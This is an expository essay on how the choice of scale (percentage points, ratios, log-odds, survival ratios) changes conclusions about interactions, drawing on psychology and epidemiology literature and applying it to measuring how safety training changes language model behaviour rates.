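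Loftus assumed that psychologists measure recall only to learn about something behind it. The psychologist Slamecka disagreed, holding that researchers could investigate forgetting without any theory of memory. Wagenmakers and colleagues, who quote him, answer that conclusions about the recall scores themselves are fine, but that extending them to an underlying process causes problems. The wording of a claim often hides this step. In a study they discuss, the increases in "recall" were larger for young adults than for older ones, and "recall" could mean either the share of items that people recalled or their ability to recall. "The training generalised weakly" can likewise describe either the rates on new prompts or how much the model learned that applies to them. Which of these a researcher needs depends on the purpose of the claim.

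There is also reason to expect removable interactions even when the underlying process is the same everywhere. After a long enough delay, recall approaches zero whatever its starting level, so people who started higher must lose more percentage points. Likewise, if safety training drives harmful compliance close to zero on all prompts, compliance must fall by more percentage points where the baseline was higher.

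Memory researchers still study this question. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, for instance, compares people who had two, four or six repetitions of the material, after 30 seconds, a day and a week. It found no substantial difference in forgetting in six of nine comparisons. If people with more repetitions recall more at every delay, the intervals do not nest, and forgetting that is equal on one scale is unequal on another. There was also a floor effect, with 9 of the 20 people who had two repetitions scoring zero after a week.

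### Two ways of drawing the same four rates

Researchers usually draw the four rates as two lines. Loftus's rule is that an interaction remains under every monotone rescaling if the lines touch or cross, whichever of the two factors is on the horizontal axis.

A plot of the rates can have "before" and "after" on the horizontal axis and a line for each set of prompts. If both rates rose, the lines cross when A starts below B and ends above it, which means that A's interval contains B's. If the plot instead has the sets on the horizontal axis, with one line for before training and one for after, the lines cross when the rate rose on one set and fell on the other.

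A researcher who draws only one of the graphs can miss a scale-free interaction. For example, if the rate rises from 20% to 30% on A and falls from 70% to 50% on B, the lines for the two sets approach each other without crossing, but the lines for before and after cross. In the running example, the lines don't cross in either graph.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, state the same rule as a comparison of sizes. Four rates yield three effects: the average effect of training, the average difference between the sets, and the interaction, defined here as half the difference between the two training effects. The smallest of the three always depends on the scale. In the running example, the interaction is removable because it is the smallest effect, at 11 points. Training lowered the rate by an average of 19 points, and the two sets differed by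 an average of 29 points.

The smallest effect can also be the average effect of training, as in the earlier example with two prompts. There, the average rise in probability was 4.55 points, the interaction was 5.45 points, and the average difference between the prompts was 54.45 points. The average rise became a fall when measured in log-odds.

Even an accurate measure of the right outcome can mislead. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who register for a 5-kilometre race either one week or three months ahead, and who run either alone or with a friend. Early registration adds two training runs a week and having a friend adds one, so the four groups train two, three, four and five times a week and finish in 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes respectively. Having a friend adds the same amount of training for early and late registrants, but it cuts five minutes from the late registrants'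 time and only one minute from the early registrants' time. An analyst who concluded from these times that friends motivate late registrants more would be wrong.

### When the intervals share an endpoint

Loftus counted interactions whose lines touch without crossing as safe from rescaling, but Wagenmakers and colleagues put them in a separate category, "borderline nonremovable". In theory, no rescaling can remove such an interaction, but establishing that one exists requires showing that two rates are exactly equal, and failing to find a significant difference does not show this.

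Equal baselines fall into this category. The two lines touch at "before", and the two intervals share an endpoint. The comparison is scale-free by the nesting test, but how reliable that result is depends on why the baselines are equal. In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, both training methods started from the same 22%. If this is one measurement of one model, the baseline is a single number and cancels out of the interaction. The claim then depends only on how the two final rates compare, so there is no need to show that two baselines match.

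When two effects come from different models, the baselines have to be measured and may differ slightly. Suppose that one model falls from 22% to 10% and another from 22.5% to 15%. Neither interval contains the other, because the second begins half a point higher. Both models cover the stretch from 15% to 22%, so the comparison depends on the first model's extra five points, between 10% and 15%, and the second's extra half point, between 22% and 22.5%. In log-odds, these are 0.46 and 0.03. Only a very odd scale would reverse the ranking, so a small mismatch of this kind matters little. This is one reason researchers sometimes design a study so that the baselines match.

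Intervals that seem to meet at zero are more likely to mislead. If safety training takes harmful compliance from 50% to 0 out of 200 responses on familiar prompts, and from 10% to 0 out of 200 on new ones, the measured intervals nest, which suggests that the effect on the familiar prompts was larger on every scale. But the true final rates could be 0.5% and 0.05%, in which case the intervals would not nest and the log-odds shift would be slightly larger on the new prompts (−5.40 against −5.29). Garcia-Marques and colleagues give the same warning about lines that touch only because a measure can't distinguish between low levels.

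Sampling error also affects intervals that nest clearly. VanderWeele's epidemiology lecture slides, *Interaction Analysis*, describe a simple test of whether two effects have opposite directions. The analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for each effect and rejects a shared direction at the 5% level if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below.

The same method works for nesting, with the roles of training and prompt set swapped. If both rates rose, A's interval contains B's when A was lower than B before training and higher afterwards. The analyst needs confidence intervals for the gap between A and B both before and after training. In the first row of the earlier table, A rose from 20% to 60% and B from 30% to 50%. With 500 independent responses behind each rate, the 90% interval for A minus B runs from −14.5 to −5.5 points before training and from 4.9 to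 15.1 points afterwards, so the nesting is well supported. With 100 responses behind each rate, the interval after training runs from −1.5 to 21.5 points, which includes zero.

### How many psychologists knew about this

Wagenmakers and colleagues published their article 33 years after Loftus's, and used much of it to examine whether psychologists had learned the argument. They found that Loftus's article had been cited 144 times by September 2010, excluding self-citations, or about 4.5 times a year. The low count is weak evidence by itself that psychologists had missed the argument, since other writers had made the same point. But Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked 14 popular undergraduate statistics textbooks, and none mentioned that rescaling can remove some interactions.

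They also gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly students and staff in psychology, including 37 master's students, 36 doctoral students and 19 professors. It described three invented experiments, each with a graph. The lines crossed in one graph, touched in another (the borderline interaction) and did neither in the third (the removable interaction). Each description ended with a conclusion about an underlying process, such as long-term memory, and respondents said how far they agreed and why. They agreed most often when the lines crossed, but accepted the conclusion about as often for the removable interaction as for the borderline one. Only four of the 100 recognised that the removable interaction was removable. The respondents were not a random sample, and some came from a seminar on formal models, whose members might be expected to know more about the problem.

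Finally, the researchers went through all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, which reported 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each.

| Type of interaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Nonremovable (lines cross) | 4 |
| Borderline (lines touch) | 42 |
| Removable | 20 |

The articles did not report the tests needed to classify about half of the interactions, so the researchers judged those by eye. The borderline figure is also hard to interpret, because a difference too small for a study to detect looks like no difference. With more data, some of the 42 might have moved into either of the other rows. Even so, only 6% of the interactions clearly supported a conclusion that did not depend on the scale, and none of the articles cited Loftus.

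These figures describe one journal in one year, but the problem extends beyond research on ageing. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, lists binary outcomes and bounded scales among the situations where interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. A behaviour rate has both features, since each response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and the rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

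### When two common scales disagree

Epidemiologists usually compare effects by subtracting risks or by dividing them. VanderWeele gives an example in which these methods point in opposite directions:

| | Second factor absent | Second factor present |
|---|---|---|
| First factor absent | 2% | 5% |
| First factor present | 7% | 12% |

The second factor raises the risk from 2% to 5% when the first is absent and from 7% to 12% when it is present. These are increases of 3 and 5 points, so the additive interaction is +0.02. But the second factor multiplies the risk by 2.5 when the first is absent and by only 1.71 when it is present. The ratio of these multipliers is 0.69, which is below 1, so on this scale the second factor has the smaller effect when the first is present. The corresponding ratio for odds is 0.70. Because the two risk intervals do not overlap, which effect is larger could depend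 on the scale.

A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Let the risk with neither factor be *p*, and suppose that one factor alone adds *x* and the other alone adds *y*. With no interaction in differences, the risk with both factors is *p* + *x* + *y*. With no interaction in ratios, it is

(*p* + *x*)(*p* + *y*)/*p* = *p* + *x* + *y* + *xy*/*p*.

The two values differ by *xy*/*p*, which is zero only if one of the factors has no effect. So if both factors have an effect and there is no interaction in differences, there must be one in ratios, and vice versa. In VanderWeele's example, the risk with both factors would have to be 10% for no interaction in differences, 17.5% for none in ratios, and 16.3% for none in odds. The actual risk is 12%, so the interaction is positive in differences but negative in ratios and odds.

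*A Tutorial on Interaction* concludes that saying two factors interact on some scale is relatively uninteresting, because it only means that both have an effect. The argument also applies to claims of equal effects. If training adds 10 percentage points to the rate on each of two sets with different baselines, the effects are equal as differences but not as ratios.

The algebra does not hold in log-odds. In the example from Greenland and colleagues, the rises from 20% to 40% and from 60% to 80% are equal both in percentage points and in log-odds, because the two intervals are symmetric around 50%. But the rate doubles in one group and rises by a third in the other, so the ratios differ.

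VanderWeele arranges the possible patterns along an "interaction continuum". When each factor alone raises the risk, an analyst can hold three of the risks fixed and gradually lower the fourth, the risk with both factors present. VanderWeele fixes the other three at 10%, 20% and 40%. In terms of training, the rate rises from 10% to 20% on set A and starts at 40% on set B, and the continuum covers every possible final rate on B. Log-odds fit between the two measures that VanderWeele uses:

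| Final rate on B | Larger rise in percentage points | Larger rise in log-odds | Larger rise as a ratio | Scale-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | B | B | B | No |
| 60% to 80% | B | B | A | No |
| 50% to 60% | B | A | A | No |
| 40% to 50% | A | A | A | No |
| Below 40% | A (B fell) | A (B fell) | A (B fell) | Yes |

At the boundaries, the two effects are equal on one of the measures. For example, if B's final rate is 50%, both sets rise by 10 percentage points. If it is 40%, training has no effect on B.

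VanderWeele says that an effect is unambiguously larger in one group only if differences and ratios agree. This condition is weaker than the nesting test. In the top row of the table, the effect on B is larger on all three measures, but the intervals are separate, so other scales can reverse the ranking. One such scale is the average number of responses until the behaviour appears, which is 1/*p* if responses are independent. This average falls by 5 on A, from 10 to 5, but if B ends at 90%, it falls by only 1.4 on B, from 2.5 to 1.1.

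## Choosing a scale by the purpose of the claim

When four rates fail the nesting test, an analyst who still wants to call one training effect larger has to choose a scale and defend the choice. Epidemiologists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly over whether to subtract risks or divide them. Many of their arguments answer different questions. An analyst needs a difference to calculate how many cases a treatment prevents, whatever the biology. Predicting how the treatment will work in a group with a different baseline requires a measure that stays the same from group to group, and experts still disagree about which measure does.

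### Counting the cases that a treatment prevents

*A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the example of a drug in short supply. Without it, 2% of patients with one genotype recover, and 4% of patients with another. With it, 5% and 9% recover. A hospital with 100 doses would cure three extra patients by treating the first genotype and five by treating the second, so it should treat the second. Choosing by ratio would favor the wrong group, because the drug multiplies the recovery rate by 2.5 in the first and only 2.25 in the second.

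Similarly, asbestos multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and by 4.7 in smokers, but removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Equal ratios can mislead too. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of venous thrombosis by about the same factor in women with and without the factor V Leiden mutation, but carriers start from a risk about seven times as high, so the same factor produces about seven times as many extra cases per woman among them. A doctor who looked only at the ratios might wrongly conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing these contraceptives.

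In the running example, if users send a million requests of each kind, training prevents 300,000 failures on the familiar kind and 80,000 on the new kind. If the developer could use the trained model for only one kind of request, it should choose the familiar kind.

This assumes that both kinds of request are equally common and their failures equally harmful. If users sent new kinds of request more than 3.75 times as often as the other kind, training would prevent more failures on the new ones. An evaluation can't measure how often users send each kind, because researchers choose the test prompts and may deliberately include many difficult ones. The developer also needs data on real traffic to convert percentage points into expected incidents.

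Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) prefer other measures, but in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* they agree that the difference in risk is, in theory, all a decision-maker needs if every case counts equally. They object that it is rarely known in advance. A doctor who knows how much a drug will lower a particular patient's risk usually already knows the patient's risk with and without it. Otherwise, the doctor must assume that the difference found in a trial also applies to this patient, and the measure's convenience is not evidence that it does.

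### Detecting causes that work together

Differences can also show that some outcomes require two causes at once. In the sufficient-cause framework, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman set out in 1976, a disease occurs when a complete set of conditions is in place. Two exposures have a sufficient-cause interaction if some people would become ill with both exposures but not with either one alone.

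Let *p*₁₁ be the risk with both exposures, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ the risks with one alone, and *p*₀₀ the risk with neither. Such people must exist if

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ > 0.

This follows from counting the people who would become ill with both exposures, a share *p*₁₁ of the population. At most *p*₁₀ of the population would also have become ill with the first exposure alone, and at most *p*₀₁ with the second alone. If *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ is less than *p*₁₁, the rest must have needed both.

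A weaker condition is enough if neither exposure ever prevents the disease in anyone, an assumption known as monotonicity. Anyone who would become ill with neither exposure would then also become ill with either one, so the sum *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ counts these people twice. Adding *p*₀₀ back corrects for this, and the condition becomes

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀ > 0,

which is the ordinary additive interaction. Both conditions also require that there is no confounding of either exposure, so that the four risks reflect the exposures and not other differences between the groups.

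In VanderWeele's earlier example, with risks of 2%, 5%, 7% and 12%, the conclusion depends on whether monotonicity is assumed. If it is, the calculation is 12 − 7 − 5 + 2 = 2 points, so at least 2% of people would become ill only if they had both exposures. Otherwise the calculation is 12 − 7 − 5 = 0, which doesn't establish that there are any such people. The smoking and asbestos data don't need the assumption, since 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88 points. If neither factor is confounded, at least 2.88% of people would get lung cancer if exposed to both factors but not if exposed to only one.

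A researcher could use the same test on a model, with fine-tuning as one factor and a trigger phrase in the prompt as the other. The researcher controls both, so confounding is not a concern. Monotonicity is harder to defend, because fine-tuning can make some responses worse and others better.

The test doesn't fit the running example, because the familiar and new prompts are different requests. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives a similar example, in which a drug might work better in people with one hair colour because a gene affects both hair colour and response to the drug. Dyeing a patient's hair would not improve the treatment. Likewise, the developer can validly report that training affected two kinds of request differently without knowing which feature of the requests caused the difference.

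We can also infer little about mechanism from a passed test. Suppose that a disease develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the probability of the first stage, and another raises that of the second to 5%. The risk is then 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. These risks pass even the stricter test, since 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.03 percentage points, although the two effects multiply and neither exposure changes what the other does. Some people do need both exposures to become ill, but only because the disease requires both stages.

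### The case for ratios

Supporters of ratios argue that they vary less between populations. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give figures for a treatment that lowers blood pressure to prevent strokes:

| Baseline risk of stroke | With treatment | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.9% | −0.6 points | 0.6 |
| 20% | 12% | −8 points | 0.6 |

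The risk ratio is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Here it is 0.6 in both groups, while the risk differences vary more than tenfold. A doctor whose patient has a baseline risk of 10% can multiply by 0.6 and predict a risk of 6% with treatment. Subtracting the risk difference from one group or the other would give 9.4% or 2%.

Some evidence suggests that this pattern is common. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a review of 125 meta-analyses. Effects varied significantly between the combined trials in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences, and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. The tutorial cautions that this gap might only mean that the statistical tests detect variation in differences more easily.

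Ratios have also helped researchers identify causes. In the 1950s, researchers who compared ratios found that smoking was strongly related to lung cancer but not to other diseases. When they compared differences, smoking seemed similarly related to both. Many researchers preferred ratios because they saw a specific effect as a sign of causation.

Logistic regression, which models log-odds, also has practical advantages. It always predicts probabilities between 0 and 1, while models of differences or risk ratios can predict impossible values, and software often fails to fit them. This convenience probably explains much of what researchers publish. In a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed an interaction, but only one reported an additive measure. Convenience doesn't justify reporting only odds ratios, though, because an analyst who fits a logistic model can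 convert its predictions back into rates.

In a case-control study, researchers have no such choice. They recruit people who have a disease and a separate group who don't, then compare their past exposures. Because the researchers decide how many of each to recruit, the share of ill people in the study doesn't measure the risk in the population. This kind of sampling doesn't change the odds ratio. For example, a developer might review every conversation that a filter has correctly flagged as harmful, but only one in a hundred of the rest. This multiplies the odds of harm in the sample by 100 both before and after training, so the factor cancels out of the odds ratio but not out of a difference in probabilities. If the developer knows the sampling rate, it can reconstruct the original rates and use any scale.

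### Recovering an additive interaction from ratios

Sometimes a paper gives only ratios, but a reader wants to know about differences. The relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, partly solves this problem. It is

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1,

where each RR is a risk divided by *p*₀₀, the risk with neither factor. Multiplying it by *p*₀₀ gives *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀, so RERI is the additive interaction divided by the baseline risk. It therefore has the same sign as the additive interaction. A value above 1 also meets the stricter condition for a sufficient-cause interaction.

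RERI does not give the size of the additive interaction. In one example from *A Tutorial on Interaction*, the four risks are 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% for men, and 1%, 2%, 2% and 5% for women. The additive interaction is 2 percentage points for both sexes, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, because women have half the baseline risk.

Suppose a paper reports that fine-tuning doubles the rate of a harmful behaviour, a trigger phrase triples it, and the two together multiply it by seven. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) is 7 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 3, so the combination adds more harmful responses than the two separate effects add up to. This excess is 0.3 percentage points if the baseline rate is 0.1%, and 15 points if it is 5%.

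Epidemiologists often put odds ratios into the RERI formula instead of risk ratios, which works when the outcome is rare in all four groups (10% is a common limit). At higher rates, the result can even have the wrong sign. With rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 75%, the additive interaction is −5 points, but the odds ratios are 4, 4 and 12, which give a RERI of +5. Behaviour rates in fine-tuning studies are often this high, so readers should check them before using this shortcut.

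### Counting the living or the dead

Risk ratios also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. In the running example, training multiplied the rate of harmful responses by 0.4 on familiar prompts and by 0.2 on new ones, so the effect looks larger on the new prompts. But it multiplied the rate of safe responses by 1.6 on familiar prompts (from 50% to 80%) and by only 1.09 on new ones (from 90% to 98%), so the effect looks larger on the familiar prompts. Differences and odds ratios avoid this problem because swapping the outcomes only reverses the sign of a difference and inverts an odds ratio.

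The Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed a solution in 1958, which Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains and defends. Sheps argued that the analyst should compare an effect with the number of people it could have reached. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise get polio, so the analyst should compare the rates of polio. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise survive, so the analyst should compare the rates of survival. For harmful effects, this gives the survival ratio,

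(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the risk without the exposure and *p*₁ the risk with it. If smoking never saves anyone's life, one minus the survival ratio is the share of would-be survivors whom it kills. The entomologist W. S. Abbott had used an equivalent formula in 1925 to measure how well insect sprays worked, since some insects would have died anyway.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate the idea with Russian roulette, in an example they take from Huitfeldt. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived the study period. The table shows the results for two groups, one healthy and one already very ill:

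| Risk of death without the game | With the game | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | +15 points | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 75% | +5 points | 1.07 | 1.29 | 0.83 |

The gun works identically in both groups, but only the survival ratio is the same.

Huitfeldt and colleagues generalise this to treatments that affect only some people. Suppose that a share *s* of patients carry a gene that makes penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction, and that carrying it is unrelated to the risk of such a reaction from other causes. Without penicillin, a share 1 − *p*₀ of patients avoid a reaction. With penicillin, only the non-carriers among them do, so

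1 − *p*₁ = (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *s*).

The survival ratio is therefore 1 − *s*, whatever the baseline. Similarly, a drug that protects a fixed share of patients has a constant risk ratio. Both results require monotonicity, and both fail if the people who respond to the treatment tend to have unusually high or low baseline risks.

The choice of scale can change a medical decision. One study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, applying the risk ratio gives a predicted risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the survival ratio from the same study gives about 1.003%. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider the lower figure much more realistic, but they describe their argument as purely theoretical and say that researchers still need to test whether survival ratios are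 stable in practice. There is better evidence for the stability of risk ratios when a treatment reduces risk.

### The headroom-normalised shift

The headroom-normalised shift equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), which is one minus the survival ratio. Sheps's argument therefore supports using it when training increases a bad behaviour. Rises from 46% to 73% and from 70% to 85% both give a shift of 0.5, because in each case half of the responses that would have been good are now bad.

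This interpretation requires that training never turned a bad response into a good one. In medicine, nobody can check this assumption directly, because each patient either is treated or isn't. Researchers who sample many responses to each prompt can at least look for prompts on which the rate of bad responses clearly fell. If they find some, the shift is a net figure and understates how many good responses turned bad.

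When training reduces a behaviour, the headroom formula uses the wrong denominator. It divides the fall by the share of responses that were already safe, which gives −0.60 for the familiar prompts in the running example and −0.09 for the new ones. It can also give values below −1, such as −4.5 for a fall from 90% to 45%. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend a measure that uses a different denominator for rises and falls. It equals the headroom-normalised shift for a rise and the risk ratio minus one for a fall, so it always lies between −1 and 1. It gives −0.6 for the familiar prompts and −0.8 for the new ones.

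Because of the switch, a rise and a fall of the same size can get scores of different sizes. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, but a fall from 60% back to 20% scores −0.67. Analysts should therefore not use this measure to decide whether a rise on one set of prompts outweighs a fall on another.

We also have less reason to expect a stable survival ratio in language models than in medicine, because language models have no history comparable to human evolution. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason why Sheps's rule suits drugs. Human ancestors never took penicillin, so natural selection never removed the genes that make it dangerous, and these genes still vary from person to person.

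### The dispute over the odds ratio

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. They argue that the odds ratio is "portable", meaning it does not depend on how common the outcome is. The risk ratio can't be portable if the odds ratio is. With an odds ratio of 4, a risk of 10% rises to 31%, one of 50% rises to 80%, and one of 80% rises to 94%, so the risk ratio falls from 3.1 to 1.6 to 1.2 as the starting risk increases.

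This derivation assumes that the odds ratio is constant, so it can't show that odds ratios are constant. An analyst who instead assumed a constant survival ratio, as in Russian roulette, could just as easily show that the odds ratio varies.

Doi and colleagues also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was, while the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common. This is more relevant, but the analysis combined trials of many treatments, so it does not show that any single treatment has the same odds ratio in different populations.

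Critics disputed the claim, and Hindy, Thalib and Harrell, writing with others from Doi's side, recalculated the critics' examples and reaffirmed that the risk ratio is not portable. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, replied that the odds ratio isn't either, and that they had already documented this empirically. Each side may be right about the measure it criticizes. The data are also hard to interpret. A control group that has few cases by chance will have both a low measured baseline risk and a high measured odds ratio, so the two would be somewhat negatively correlated even if the true odds ratio never changed.

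Huitfeldt and colleagues add a theoretical objection. Suppose two groups have the same share of people who respond to a treatment but different baseline risks. If an equal share of responders guaranteed equal odds ratios, the two groups combined would also have that odds ratio, because their share of responders is the same. But pooling groups with different baselines moves the odds ratio towards 1, as in the earlier example from Greenland and colleagues. An equal share of responders therefore can't explain a constant odds ratio. Some other mechanism might, but this argument doesn't show whether language models contain one.

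### A new mix of requests and a new kind of request

Colnet and colleagues ask which measures are easiest to carry from a trial to a different population, and they favour the difference. In one simulation, six patient characteristics affected the outcome, and four of them were distributed differently in the new population. The researchers needed data on all four to predict the other measures there, but to predict the average difference they needed only the two of these that changed the size of the effect.

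This advantage applies when the population is a new mix of groups whose effects are already known. Suppose a new product receives 20% familiar requests and 80% new ones. Training lowers the overall rate of harmful compliance by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4 points, from 18% to 5.6%. The share of failures that remains is 31%, which is the average of 40% for familiar requests and 20% for new ones, weighted by each kind's original number of failures. The overall odds ratio isn't an average of the two groups' odds ratios, because the odds fall by a factor of 3.7 overall, which is less than for either kind of request alone.

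The advantage disappears if the difference itself depends on the baseline, as it does in Russian roulette. Suppose that the developer now wants to predict the effect on a third kind of request, with a baseline rate of 30%. The prediction depends both on the scale and on which existing result the developer extrapolates from:

| Measure assumed to stay the same | Predicted rate, from familiar prompts | Predicted rate, from new prompts |
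|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 0% | 22% |
| Ratio of harmful rates | 12% | 6% |
| Odds ratio | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Ratio of safe rates | Impossible (−12%) | 23.8% |

The odds ratio gives the most consistent predictions here because the two log-odds shifts happen to be similar. The example is invented and has only two sets of prompts, so it can't show that this would hold for a third.

The choice of scale has larger consequences for rises from a very low baseline. Suppose fine-tuning raises a harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3% on ordinary prompts. On prompts where the baseline rate is 20%, a constant risk ratio predicts a rise to 60%, a constant odds ratio 43%, and a constant survival ratio or difference 20.2%. A developer can often measure the new rate by running the trained model on those prompts, so the choice of scale matters most for situations that the developer can't test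 before release.

The researchers in the running example can now say more precisely that training averted fewer failures per million on new kinds of request than on familiar ones, but removed a larger share of the failures (80% compared with 60%). They can't conclude from either comparison how well the training would work on a third kind of request.

| Purpose of the claim | Suitable scale | Do experts agree? |
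|---|---|---|
| Estimate how many incidents training will prevent | Percentage-point difference, multiplied by traffic | Yes |
| Decide where to use a limited intervention | Percentage-point difference, weighted by traffic and severity | Yes |
| Report what share of the original failures remains | Ratio of the rates after and before training | Yes, as a description |
| Report what share of good responses turned bad | Headroom-normalised shift | Yes, if training never turned bad responses good |
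| Predict the effect on a new mix of known kinds of request | Percentage-point difference for each kind, weighted by the new mix | Largely, if the effect on each kind stays the same |
| Predict the effect at a new baseline | Risk ratio for falls and survival ratio for rises, or odds ratio for both | No |
| Show that some outcomes need two causes together | Additive interaction, with the stricter condition if monotonicity is doubtful | Yes on the test, but it reveals little about mechanism |
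| Compare effects when the sampling rates of good and bad outcomes are unknown | Odds ratio | Yes, because the data allow little else |

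## Whether language models give a reason to prefer log-odds

In medicine, a theoretical objection to the odds ratio is that equal shares of responders don't produce equal odds ratios, so something else would have to keep the ratio constant. In language models, this could be the formula that calculates the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word), because log-odds are its natural unit. But most behaviours that researchers care about take many tokens, and a grader decides whether they occurred.

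### From scores to probabilities

At each step, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …].

Dividing *p*ᵢ by 1 − *p*ᵢ cancels the denominator, so the token's log-odds are

*z*ᵢ − ln(sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all the other tokens).

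If training adds a constant *c* to *z*ᵢ and leaves the other scores alone, the token's log-odds rise by *c*, whatever its probability was before. With *c* = 1, a probability of 1% becomes 2.7%, 50% becomes 73.1%, and 90% becomes 96.1%. The log-odds of a group of tokens, such as all the words that might open a refusal, also rise by *c* if every score in the group rises by *c* and the other scores stay the same.

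Sampling settings can change how a rise in a token's score affects its log-odds. Many evaluations divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, a rise of 1.0 in the score shifts the log-odds by 1.43. Some evaluations also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, and then this relationship no longer holds. A discarded token has a probability of zero until its score rises enough to pass the cut-off.

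A bigger gap in the argument is that softmax gives no reason to expect the same shift *c* on every prompt. Any change in a model's token probabilities can be written as a change in its logits, so saying that training "acts on logits" is true but uninformative. Comparing effects in log-odds is justified only if the shift is about the same size on prompts with different baselines. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which imitates fine-tuning by changing the logits directly, shows why this is doubtful. In a single context, an idealised training step does add to the logits. But to apply the effect of a training example to a different prompt, the method has to pass the shift through an operator that adapts it to the new context, which would be unnecessary if the shift were constant.

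### Training on a pass/fail reward

There is a better theoretical argument for one kind of training, and it covers whole responses. In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, a checker gives each response 1 or 0, and training makes passing responses more common. Developers often add a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the original model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the ideal result. It multiplies the original probability of every passing response by exp(1/*β*), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a share *A* of responses passed before training, the new share is

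*A* exp(1/*β*) / [1 − *A* + *A* exp(1/*β*)].

The odds of passing rise by a factor of exp(1/*β*), so the log-odds shift by exactly 1/*β*, regardless of response length. Reaching a 90% pass rate takes a log-odds shift of 4.4 from a 10% baseline and 2.2 from a 50% baseline. If developers use the same *β* for every prompt, the ideal shift is the same for all of them.

Real training may not reach the ideal model, which keeps the relative probabilities of all the passing responses. Dymetman argues that actual models often can't represent such a distribution. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first and last symbols match, but it chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. As the penalty weakened, the pass rate rose to nearly 100%, but only because the model concentrated its output on fewer sequences. At 1/*β* = 5, three of the nine passing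 sequences made up 97% of the output, and at 1/*β* = 100, a single sequence made up 99.6%.

Some developers also drop the penalty, in which case the ideal pass rate is 100% and the ideal log-odds shift is infinite. And the derivation applies only to prompts on which the model was rewarded, so the researchers in the running example can't use it to predict what will happen on new kinds of request.

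### In-context examples and steering

The most direct evidence that equal interventions cause equal log-odds shifts comes from methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. One is to put worked examples in the prompt. Another is steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that the two add up in log-odds:

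log-odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*),

where *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because no term combines *m* and *N*, a given amount of steering should shift the log-odds equally, whether the examples have left the rate at 5% or at 80%.

To test this, the researchers asked models whether they would make various statements, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". The examples and the steering both pushed the model towards a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. For each of five personas, they combined 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths. They fitted the formula to the results at most of the strengths and used it to predict the results at the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B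 and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

The fit was worse, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers back towards 50%, and in another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because models adopted the personas after relatively few examples, so many of the probabilities were close to 100%, and a different S-shaped curve might have fitted about as well.

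Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each persona, and steering had less effect on narcissism than on the other personas. So their results support equal shifts at different baselines only within one kind of question. The running example requires equal shifts across kinds, because its familiar and new prompts are different kinds of request.

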